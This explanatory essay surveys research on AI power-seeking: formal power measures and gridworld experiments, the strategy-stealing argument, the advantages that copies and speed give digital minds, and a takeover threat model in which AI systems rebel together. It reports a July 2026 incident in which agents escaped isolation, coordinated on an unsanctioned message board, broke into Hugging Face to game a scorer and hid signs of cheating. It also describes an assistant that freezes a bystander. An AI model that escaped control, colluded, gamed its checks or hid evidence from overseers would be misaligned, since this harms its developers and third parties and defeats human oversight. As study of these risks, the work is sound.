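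To test the idea, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated human and a robot in a small grid. The human wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot didn't know this goal and counted every open cell as a possible one. They trained the robot five times from different random starting points, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn several useful steps without knowing the human's goal, but it was an easy test of the measure because opening the door helps with nearly every goal on the far side. The experiment also had only one human, so it couldn't test how the robot would share power between people. Heitzig and Potham describe it as a proof of concept and call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

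### Two players with opposed goals

The measures so far each describe one party at a time. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) extends POWER to several players. A player's POWER is the reward she could expect if she chose the best action for each goal she might have, while everyone else kept their current strategies.

In a simple game, Mia and Tom each put down a coin. Mia gets a point if both coins show the same side, and Tom gets it if they differ. If they both always play heads, Mia wins every round. But Tom could win every round by switching to tails, so each of them has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2, although there is only one point to win each round. If they both toss their coins instead, neither can expect more than half a point whatever they do, and the total is 1.

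Stavrianos proves this for every game in which the players' rewards always add up to the same amount. Their total POWER is at least that amount, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Any surplus comes from mistakes that another player could exploit. As the players improve, the surplus disappears, and then one of them can gain POWER only if another loses it. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity.

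In the comments on the post, adamShimi objected that this was fairly obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves your opponents with less. Turner replied that it had surprised him because he had assumed the total would be constant however badly people played. Stavrianos also commented that playing better lowers your opponents' POWER without changing your own.

POWER has a weakness as a way to compare humans with AI systems. A human who is losing to an AI system still has high POWER if a winning reply exists, even if no human will ever find it. The AI system's main advantage may be its ability to find such replies, which POWER does not measure.

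Games in which the players' rewards add up to a fixed total are also an extreme case. The beekeeper and the quarry owner, for example, could both gain if the quarry owner sprayed water on his dust. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards would each have as much POWER as if everyone else were working for them, but left the cases between these two extremes for future research.

Turner has since added a warning to Stavrianos's post on his own website. Like Christiano, he thinks we can't simply infer an AI system's goals from the rewards used to train it. POWER still means the same thing as a measure of ability, because we can still use a reward function to score outcomes, but choosing a distribution of reward functions for an actual AI system becomes harder.

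### Experiments with a human and an AI system

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured how POWER depends on the positions of two simulated agents that share a grid. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. The human first learns the best way to pursue each of her possible goals while the AI system moves at random. The experimenters then freeze her behaviour and let the AI system learn the best response to it. They use this order because AI systems will probably learn much faster than people, so the human would hardly change while the AI system learns. This gives the AI system a decisive advantage from the start.

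Their early experiments used a grid of nine cells and varied how similar the two agents' goals were. When the goals were identical, any position that was good for one agent was equally good for the other. The human had slightly more POWER with the AI system in the centre and herself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI system made better use of the extra freedom on her behalf. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs across positions was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. When the experimenters mixed the two cases in different proportions, the correlation between the agents' POWERs stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

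Harris and simonsdsuo then moved to a maze of 31 cells and kept the goals unrelated. With short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), the correlation between their POWERs was −0.54. When the agents could not occupy the same cell, it was −0.45. Both then had less POWER when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. With far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), the same rule made the conflict worse, and the correlation went from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI system had the most POWER, and the human very little, when the AI system could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This effect appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

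So the two sides' interests can conflict even if neither wants to harm the other. But a negative correlation doesn't mean that each gain for one was an equal loss for the other. When the agents could pass through each other, the human's POWER fell when the AI system occupied a good position. The AI system's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, so it gained almost nothing from restricting her freedom.

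The conflict also depends on how the experimenters sampled the goals. They gave each agent a separate random reward for every combination of the two positions, so whenever the AI system moved, the value to the human of every cell around her changed. If each agent had cared only about its own position, and the two could walk through each other, neither would have affected the other's POWER. Random goals of this kind are not neutral, because they make each agent care a great deal about what the other is doing. Some human goals depend this heavily on other people's actions, but many don't. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study, and suggest trying more realistic distributions of rewards.

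### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI system with no goals of its own can also reduce someone's power when it is only trying to help somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this using a five-by-five grid with three simulated agents: a user, an assistant that works for the user, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. Boxes block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

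They measured how strongly the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later. This is a version of empowerment based on how the bystander actually behaves instead of the best possible way of choosing actions. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this measure was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The percentages below are the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

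| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant was not always worse for the bystander. The two training objectives gave similar results when the assistant could move only the boxes next to it, but very different ones when it could also freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant learned to freeze the bystander because a moving bystander interfered with its plans for the user. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to do this. The 27% figure may also be low partly because the assistant used for comparison acts at random, and so presumably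 freezes the bystander now and then.

In some layouts the bystander's loss did the user little or no good. In one, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box, but it learned to leave it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Yang and colleagues report that assistants chose actions that harmed the bystander even when other actions would have helped both people. They also prove that the bystander must end up with less empowerment overall if the losses from such actions outweigh any gains elsewhere. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows why the assistant's objective matters, since the objective determines how often the assistant takes the harmful actions that the layout makes possible.

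In a further trial with 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so some of the bystander's gain came at the user's expense. The sum gives the user and the bystander equal weight, and they say there is no ground truth about whom an assistant should prioritise.

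## Why would a majority of resources now secure a majority of influence later?

A party's share of the world's resources today is a good guide to its share of long-run influence only if no other party's resources grow much faster. The usual reason to expect this is that a majority can do whatever a minority does. The idea comes from a board-game proof in which one player "steals" the other's strategy.

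### Stealing a strategy in Hex

The mathematician John Nash found the proof in the late 1940s while studying the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top and bottom of the board with an unbroken chain of her stones, and the other tries to connect the left and right sides. Exactly one of them always succeeds, so there are no draws. Nash proved that whoever goes first can always win if she plays perfectly.

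Suppose Ruth goes first and Sam, going second, has a strategy that beats anything she does. Ruth could put her first stone anywhere and then pretend to be the second player, answering each of Sam's moves as his strategy would, with the board turned round to suit her sides. If the strategy requires a stone where she put her first one, she can play anywhere else instead. An extra stone never hurts her, so she would win too. They can't both win, so Sam's strategy can't exist. As there are no draws, one of them must have a winning strategy, and it has to be Ruth.

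The proof doesn't show which moves Ruth should make. Sam might beat her every evening because she can't find the strategy that the proof shows must exist. The same kind of argument proves that the first player can always avoid losing at gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, but the second player often wins when ordinary people play.

Ruth uses the strategy that Sam would have used in her place. If she copied his moves as he made them, she would be a move behind. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is similar in both respects. The assumption is that humans have a strategy as good as the AI system's, but this doesn't guarantee that they will find it, or that they can wait to see what the AI system does without falling behind.

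Nash's argument requires the game to be symmetric, so that both players have the same moves with the same results, and it requires that an extra move never hurts. In Go, each player tries to surround more territory, Black goes first, and either player may pass. If White had a winning strategy, Black could pass on her first turn and use it herself. But modern rules break the symmetry by giving White a few points, known as komi, to make up for going second. If Black passes, she takes White's place in the order of play but doesn't get the komi. Suppose that with perfect play Black would surround 7 points more than White. With the same moves, she wins if the komi is 6.5 and loses if it is 7.5. An AI system that doesn't need breathable air has something like komi, because it could do what humans do and come out better off.

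In chess, an extra move can hurt because players may not pass. In one well-known ending, each side has only a king and a pawn. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the opponent's. Whoever has to move must leave his pawn undefended and loses. Chess players call this zugzwang. The first move usually helps White, but because such positions exist, the strategy-stealing argument can't prove that White can always at least draw.

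### Christiano's argument

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to the long-run future. Christiano thinks the outcome depends on what is possible and on how much influence each set of preferences has. Our decisions today do little to change what is possible in the long run, because that depends mostly on distant stars that we can't yet affect. We could reach more of them if we settled space sooner, but Christiano expects our decisions to change the date by decades, which is very little compared with the time over which stars change. So unless we cause our own extinction, we affect the long-run future mainly by changing how much influence different preferences have.

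Christiano also expects groups with different preferences to eventually reach efficient outcomes, where no change would be better for everyone. If spraying water on the dust would help both the beekeeper and the quarry owner, they will probably agree to do it sooner or later. How they divide the gains depends on how much influence each of them has. He accepts that bargaining can fail, so he expects only that conflicts will usually end this way.

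People's preferences get much of their weight today from the resources those people control, and ways of gathering resources look easy to copy. Suppose a misaligned AI system designs a better battery, sells it and invests the profits. An aligned AI system can do the same but invest the profits for its users.

Other strategies are harder to steal. Someone might prefer to work with people who share her values, which gives those values more influence without making her any richer. Christiano thinks others can steal this strategy if their values are at least as common as hers, so a minority couldn't steal it from a majority. He also imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever procedural move helps one set of values and no similar move helps another. Those who lose out might have to set up a parliament with different rules, and he isn't sure that this would always work.

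Christiano considers the assumption plausible enough to be a default, though he doesn't claim to have a clean argument for it. He then lists eleven ways it could fail.

### Taylor's theorems

The mathematical part of Christiano's argument relies on a result by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. She considers a game in which *n* players choose their actions at the same time and then divide a fixed prize. Their shares depend on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions they also swap shares, and nobody else's share changes. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together.

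Taylor's Theorem 2 covers a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows the other players' policies (the probabilities with which they choose each action), it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

In the standard case there are 99 human players and one AI system, so k is 100. Suppose they are all prospectors who can look for gold in the hills or along the river. The AI system goes to the river with 70% probability. The proof then takes three steps.

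1. Each human makes her own random choice, independently of everyone else, and also goes to the river with a probability of 70%.
2. All 100 players are now choosing in the same way. Because the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share.
3. The shares always add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100 and the humans together expect 99/100.

The location of the gold doesn't appear in the proof. If the gold is in the hills, most of the humans will probably look in the wrong place, but the AI system is just as likely to do the same.

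This guarantee covers only the expected share. If the rules gave the whole prize to a single winner, the humans would have a 99% chance of getting everything and a 1% chance of getting nothing. Some people would find that much worse than keeping 99% for certain.

A minority with several members can coordinate, so the majority has to copy it in groups. If the AI side had 10 of the 100 players, the humans would form nine groups of 10. Each group would choose its joint plan at random, with the same probabilities as the AI side, and wouldn't need to coordinate with the other groups. Taylor mentions this independence because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Keeping a common secret among 90 people might be hopeless, but each group has to keep its plans secret among only 10 members, as many as the AI side has.

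A majority can sometimes get much more than its proportional share. Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that in some symmetric games, any majority can get nearly everything. In one such game, 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who pick the most popular number split the prize equally. A coalition of 51 can choose a number at random and all pick it. Each of the 49 outsiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing that number and would then get at most 1/52 of the prize, so together they can expect less than 0.1% of it.

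So no strategy can guarantee a minority a decent share in every symmetric game. If humans dropped below half of the players, they could no longer rely on Taylor's theorems for protection. However, the 51 players in this example need a shared secret, so a spy could spoil their plan.

Taylor points out a major difficulty in applying Theorem 2 to the real world. All her players choose from the same list of actions, but the best way to gain resources usually depends on where you are and what you already have. A mining company that strikes copper in its own valley gives a competitor no reason to drill in a different valley. The competitor might do just as well, though, if it copied the method the first company used to choose where to drill. Taylor suggests treating each action in her game as such a method, which turns a player's circumstances into a plan for getting resources. But it isn't obvious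 how to work out a method from another agent's behaviour, and she leaves this problem for future research.

### How a majority can lose

A majority can get less than its proportional share, even though it can copy the minority and still have members to spare. A reader of Taylor's post initially thought her theorem ruled out something like this, but then found a counterexample. In a simplified version, five people each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the less common colour divide the money equally. The game is symmetric, and one player's gain is always someone else's loss.

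Ines and Karl form a coalition. Ines chooses red and Karl chooses blue. The other three players also act together, and they can even see these choices before making their own. If all three choose blue, four people pay a dollar each and Ines collects $4, so she and Karl are $3 ahead after his payment. The three players do better if two of them choose blue and one chooses red. The three blue players then pay $1 each, and the two red players receive $1.50 each. Ines and Karl are still 50 cents ahead, and the majority is 50 cents behind. Choosing more reds than blues gives the same results with the colours reversed, so the majority can't avoid a loss.

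Two members of the majority have copied Ines and Karl perfectly, and as a pair they are also 50 cents ahead. But the fifth player has to choose a colour too, and whichever he chooses becomes the more common one, so he always pays and costs his own side money.

The counterexample is consistent with Theorem 2. To convert the results into shares of a fixed prize, we add 1 to each player's winnings and divide by 5. The majority, which contains 60% of the players, then gets half of the prize. This is exactly what the theorem guarantees to a coalition with between half and two-thirds of the players. Larger versions of the game, with more colours, show that no better guarantee is possible.

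The guarantee therefore depends on how many complete copies of the minority fit into the majority. If there are *q* copies, the majority can expect at least q/(q + 1) of the prize. With 100 players, this gives the following figures.

| Players on the AI side | Players on the human side | Complete human copies of the AI side | Lowest expected human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99% |
| 3 | 97 | 32 | just under 97% |
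| 10 | 90 | 9 | 90% |
| 30 | 70 | 2 | about 67% |
| 34 | 66 | 1 | 50% |

The leftover players make almost no difference when the AI side is small, so the result still holds in the standard case. They matter much more once the AI side has over a third of the players. For example, humans with 66% of the world's resources couldn't use the theorem to show that they would keep more than half.

### What copying does to growth rates

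Taylor's players act only once, whereas real parties can reinvest what they gain. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, Xu considers a hedge fund with $1 million that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. If the competitor triples its money every year and the original fund doubles its own, as in his other investment example, the competitor will hold more than half of their combined wealth after about 5.4 years. After ten years, the competitor will have about $5.9 billion and the original fund about $920 million, raising the competitor's share from 10% to 86.5%. An AI system that started with a tenth of all power would gain on humanity in the same way if their power grew at these rates.

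The original fund can prevent this by dividing its remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 each that all use the competitor's methods. Each of the nine should then grow as fast as the competitor on average, so the original owner keeps 90% of the total. Ten funds making the same trades would probably each earn less than a single fund would, because they would bid for the same assets. But this would reduce the competitor's returns too, so the original owner's share should stay at 90%.

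The nine funds must know what the competitor is doing and be able to do it themselves, which may take time. If they needed three years to catch up with its methods, the competitor's share would rise from 10% to about 27% and then stay there. But if the competitor kept inventing better methods, and the nine funds always took three years to copy them, its share would rise further each time.

A lasting difference in growth rates can therefore reduce humanity's share of resources more than a much larger one-time gain by an AI system. Suppose an AI system that starts with 1% of the world's resources suddenly multiplies its holdings by ten, while humans keep what they had. It would still have only about 9% of the new total. If instead its holdings grew 1% a year relative to humanity's, they would equal humanity's after about 460 years and then overtake them. That is a short time compared with the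 future Christiano has in mind.

### Is the assumption good enough?

Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption is a good enough approximation to reason with, despite its possible failures. In the comments on his post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected to the word "assumption". He thought Christiano was proposing a goal, to make it true that humans can match the strategies of misaligned AI systems. That goal would be sensible only if it were not too hard to achieve and would give us most of what we really want. Otherwise, he suggested, it might be better to seek a large enough lead to stop misaligned systems from arising, or to persuade the world's governments to stop them together.

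Christiano replied that he had meant an assumption one could make for the sake of argument. For example, a researcher might say that a certain way of building AI would turn out all right if the strategy-stealing assumption held. Christiano agreed that the research goal needed a better name. But Dai also thought it unjustified to treat successful copying as the default. He wanted a detailed account of how an AI system could respect its user's wishes, including mistaken ones, and still keep up with a misaligned system that had no such restriction. Christiano answered that the user could simply want the AI system to gather influence for her to use later.

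*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) is more sceptical. It points out that Nash's kind of argument doesn't strictly apply, because humans and AI systems aren't taking turns in a two-player game. It finds only weak support in Taylor's results, since Theorem 1 covers only a very special type of game and Theorem 2 requires the majority to know the other side's strategy. A misaligned AI system would have strong reason to hide its strategy, and might be able to do things that humans can't. The post argues that removing these obstacles would mean solving most of what is usually called the alignment problem, so the strategy-stealing assumption doesn't break that problem into easier parts.

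The post still uses strategy-stealing as a source of intuitions about competition. Many contests depend mainly on a single resource, and if everyone can see how to get it, nobody has to steal a strategy. In the computer game StarCraft, for example, players gather minerals and gas to build armies, and the player with the higher income usually wins in the long run, even though the armies have different kinds of units. This gives Christiano's side some support, because it suggests that equal resources can produce roughly equal power without identical moves. But StarCraft's designers adjusted the armies many times to make them evenly matched, and nobody has done the same for humans and AI systems.

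One commenter on the post agreed that humans with aligned AI systems would keep their share of the future if they could do everything that misaligned systems could. The commenter thought Christiano's list described the possible failures of this assumption very well, but concluded from it that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false" and not worth spending time on.

People who accept much the same list of problems can still reach opposite verdicts. Humans who start with 99% of resources could survive several one-time losses, so the number of problems doesn't settle the matter. If an AI system doubled its holdings relative to humanity's five times, it would still have less than a quarter of the total. But a single advantage would ruin the approximation if it let the AI system destroy the human side or outgrow it indefinitely. The commenter is right if such an advantage exists and humans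 can't block it, while Christiano's verdict is reasonable if there isn't one. In either case, the assumption can be a useful baseline because it directs attention to whatever might make one side's power grow faster than the other's.

The disagreement turns on several premises:

- Humans have capable AI systems on their side. They couldn't copy much if every powerful system were misaligned, or if one system took control before the others existed.
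- Humans can find strategies as good as the AI system's and carry them out in time. Secrecy or a surprise attack could prevent this.
- The same strategy serves both sides about equally well, unlike one that makes the air unbreathable.
- Human groups can coordinate as well as an AI side of the same size.
- The total to be divided is roughly fixed. If a contest destroys most of the prize, copying might still give humans 99% of what is left, but that could be very little. Some defenders of the assumption think the total would be nearly fixed for people who care mostly about long-run resources, provided that we had almost completely solved alignment.
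- Flexible influence is what humans want, and 99% of it is nearly as good as all of it. People also want to stay alive and sane while they compete, and they may use their influence badly. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* adds that it is a question for moral philosophy whether 99% of the best possible future would be acceptable. Christiano assumes that it would.

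## What can AI systems do to gain power that humans cannot?

A majority can copy a minority's methods only if it can carry them out. Taylor's players all choose from the same list of actions, but an AI system may be able to take actions that people can't. For example, it can run a thousand copies of itself at once, while a person has only one body and needs to sleep.

People can often use machines to do what they can't do themselves. A farmer isn't strong enough to pull a plough all day, but she can use a tractor, and if her neighbour buys one too, neither gains an advantage over the other. Similarly, whoever controls an AI system benefits from its abilities to copy itself, think quickly, pass on skills and work without air, so humans with aligned AI systems might match these advantages. Other advantages depend on the system's goals. For example, a thousand copies will work together without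 quarrelling only if they have a suitable goal. To match an advantage of this kind, humans would have to adopt the goal or find a substitute for it.

### Copies, speed and skills

Copying a digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, takes very little time, and the only cost is access to the hardware. Producing a working human adult takes nine months of pregnancy and then two or three decades. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child to age 18 in the United States.

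Copies of an AI system can bring in wealth even if each earns very little. Sotala follows the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that making another copy is profitable as long as it earns more than the cost of its hardware, so wages fall towards that cost. If a company owned ten million copies and each earned 10 cents an hour more than it cost to run, the company would make a profit of a million dollars an hour.

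Copies of an AI system could also gain political power by outvoting people, but only where the law lets them vote. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

Speed is another advantage. Sotala notes that a mind that runs 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking each year. Suppose, in the standard case, that each side doubles its resources for every year of its own thinking time. If the AI system thinks 10% faster, it doubles its resources eleven times while humans double theirs ten times. Starting from 1%, it would catch up with humanity after about 66 years.

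Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect a much larger difference, because computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire. They think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a mind could do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

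But resources rarely grow at the speed of thought. Wheat takes months to ripen however fast the farmer thinks, and Sotala mentions the time needed to build new computers as a similar bottleneck. Extra processors also help only with work that they can share. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from *n* processors as

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n),

where f is the fraction of the work that the processors can divide among themselves. If f is 95%, a thousand processors do the work just under 20 times faster than one does, and a million do hardly any better.

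Running an AI faster also uses hardware that could run more copies of it. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, until it is running well above human speed. An owner could therefore use the same hardware to run one copy at a hundred times human speed or a hundred copies at human speed. The fast copy would be better at working through a long proof, while the hundred slower copies would be better at answering telephones. Counting speed and numbers as separate advantages would count the same hardware twice. A company can already get the benefit of numbers by hiring a hundred people, but hiring them doesn't make any of them think faster.

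Copying also reduces total training time. If a surgeon needs 10,000 hours of study, a hundred human surgeons need a million hours. A digital mind could study for 10,000 hours and then make a hundred copies, an average of 100 hours each. Sotala adds that digital minds might share a single skill with minds that aren't copies of them, but only if someone could separate that skill from the rest of the mind.

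Finally, a digital mind could improve itself by changing thousands of its copies in different ways, testing them for a long time and keeping the best. Some improvements would need no new hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning problem on which computers' performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. However, that was a single, well-defined problem. Sotala accepts that minds might be much harder to improve if intelligence is a collection of special tricks.

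### Living without a biosphere

Pollution, disease and ageing need not harm a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom also expect such minds to need far fewer resources than people. In one of their hypothetical examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

A party with low living costs can reinvest more of its income. Suppose a human and an AI system each earn 10% a year on their capital. The human spends three-fifths of her earnings on food and rent, and the AI spends a tenth of its earnings on electricity. The human's capital then grows by 4% a year and the AI's by 9%. This would matter less in the standard case, because humans with 99% of the world's resources could meet their basic needs with a small part of their income.

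Digital minds could also work in places where people can't easily live. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most of the solar system's resources are in outer space. They think a society with access to these resources could quickly outgrow others and eventually leave them powerless in a conflict. Humans could send machines to collect the resources, but they would still need a habitable planet to live on, whereas an AI system that cared only about paperclips would not.

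### Copies that want the same thing

People in large groups often fail to cooperate even when everyone would gain. Sotala explains this using the work of the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose each of 100 villagers can pay $10 towards a flood wall, and every $10 spent prevents $20 of damage, spread evenly across the village. A villager who pays gets back only 20 cents, so a selfish villager leaves it to the others. If everyone cared only about the village's total wealth, they would all pay without being forced to.

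Sotala suggests that copies of one mind could cooperate to the point of accepting their own deletion if that helped the group, because they might share a single goal and have no separate interests. Bostrom and Shulman note that such a group might have an advantage in war, since it wouldn't mind individual casualties as long as it could recover. It would also be hard to deter by law, because threatening to punish one member would have little effect. They suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or whoever created it.

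Copying doesn't guarantee this kind of unity. Bostrom and Shulman say that copies will have identical motives if their goals are non-indexical, meaning they don't refer to whoever has them. For example, a system that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist would have an ally in its copy, but a system that wants to own as many paperclips as possible would be competing with its copy for them.

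A human owner could get similar unity from a thousand copies of an AI system that all wanted to follow her instructions. But if two owners disagreed, their copies would be as divided as the owners. A dictator with loyal AI systems might coordinate as well as a misaligned system could, while a democracy with the same systems would still have to settle its citizens' disagreements.

Sotala also discusses an argument by James Bach that corporations, governments and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. Bach expected AI to make such organisations stronger without fundamentally changing them. Sotala replies that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small groups within them can divert them from their original purpose. If Sotala is right, AI systems' advantage over humans should be greatest in projects that need very many workers.

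### Agreements between systems with different goals

AI systems that don't share a goal might still form a coalition. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano worried that agents with easily stated values could do this more efficiently than humans. If one system wanted paperclips and another wanted postage stamps, they could build a successor that made both in agreed proportions, and each could check that its own goal was included. Two people would find this harder because neither could write down everything she cares about.

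Christiano's reply to this worry is that people can cooperate without stating their values. If one group had 60% of the resources and another had 40%, they could pool everything and hold a lottery at those odds to decide who would direct it. They could also gather wealth together and then divide it, with each group spending its share as it liked. Or they could share governance, making decisions jointly as they arose.

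A lottery leaves the loser with nothing, a risk many people would refuse. Dividing the proceeds works well for money but less well for a single planet's climate. Shared governance can be slow, and a small faction may capture it. In the standard case humans could bear a one-time loss, but slow decisions would be more dangerous if they reduced humanity's growth rate every year.

A coalition also needs its members to keep their promises. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Two rivals that each spend a fifth of their income on defences against the other could use one to verify that both had disarmed, and then invest the savings. A treaty bot could also apply terms that require judgement, which are hard to write into an ordinary contract.

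Both sides would have to trust the bot. They could build it together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Alternatively, the less sophisticated side could design it and the more sophisticated side could inspect it, but this works only if the less sophisticated side can design a good enough bot. Either approach could fail for a treaty between humans and a much more capable AI system. Two AI systems of similar ability might have less trouble, and could then make agreements with each other that neither could make with humans.

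Parties that can verify an agreement may still fail to reach one. Bostrom and Shulman think AI will probably help more with enforcing deals than with making them, and that it could also make deception easier. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* argues that AI systems with different owners can't be expected to start with the same beliefs about one another's private information. Suppose two systems each expect to win 70% of a disputed resource by fighting, but to suffer losses equal to 10% of it. Neither would accept less than 60%, so no division could satisfy both, even if a perfect treaty bot would enforce it.

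### Joining in because others will

AI systems could also act together without making an agreement. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, imagines a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If one misbehaves, the others stop it or alert humans, but this protection fails if they all misbehave at once.

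He compares the situation to a revolt or a coup. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and it takes 60 of them to overpower humanity and the systems that stay loyal. A system that expects the others to behave does best to behave too, because it would be defeated if it rebelled alone. But if it expects at least 59 others to rebel, it may do best to join them. Both peace and revolt are therefore stable, and the systems don't need a common goal to rebel. Each might only want control over the measurements that determine its own reward.

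A war or another shock could give AI systems an advantage by making it harder for humans to respond. A few systems might also start to misbehave, which would lead others to expect success and join in. Christiano thinks peace becomes less stable as takeover gets easier. If a takeover required only 10 systems instead of 60, a fault in a few of them could lead the rest to join.

The argument requires many systems to have similar faults, which could happen if developers trained them in similar ways. Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative, with probabilities in the tens of percent.

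### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence so far of large-scale coordination among AI systems comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

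The two firms were METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model working on its own task. They were supposed to be unable to communicate, but about 1,200 found and used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

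Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to get the automatic scorer to pass their work anyway. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. The agents were cheating on a test, and the findings don't suggest they were trying to gain lasting influence over the world.

The agents organised themselves quickly, and more than 50 were using the board within a few hours of its first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of the board's assignments while it was active. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job and telling others to stop.

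A reliable way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which Olson's selfish villagers wouldn't do. This resembles the self-sacrifice that Sotala imagined, but METR says that some of the agents who took this risk believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. They may have thought they had little to lose, which makes their behaviour weaker evidence of a shared goal.

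The agents were also a poor test of cooperation between different AI systems. Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to the internal research model and only about 5% to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Runs of a single model can probably cooperate more easily than systems built by rival companies. The LessWrong version of METR's report also describes an agent on the board that decided not to join after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

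Better coordination didn't always improve the agents' judgement. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to cheat that METR thinks would have worked. They then spent days trying to hide signs of cheating because they believed the scorer would look for them, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added that check.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning, but the records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity, and they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. The coordination therefore wasn't limited to that week,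 but we know much less about the rest of it.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. In his 2023 talk, Christiano described one way warnings could stop while the danger remained. If developers train AI systems not to repeat each failure they discover, the systems may learn to behave well, or they may learn to misbehave only when nobody will be able to correct them.

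### Copies on other people's computers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on resources OpenAI supplied. Many joined the message board when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and the attack wound down after many of the runs ended on 12 July. An AI system that wanted to keep its power would need computers its developer couldn't switch off. It could buy them with money it had earned or break into other people's.

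In 2012, Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run roughly 12,000 copies of itself on hacked computers. He assumed that it could take over as many machines as the most successful criminals of the day, which one study put at 350,000. At the time, a volunteer computing project with 290,000 machines could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 350,000 machines could perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁵. Sotala also assumed that future computers would be a hundred times more powerful, and that each copy would need 10¹³ operations a second.

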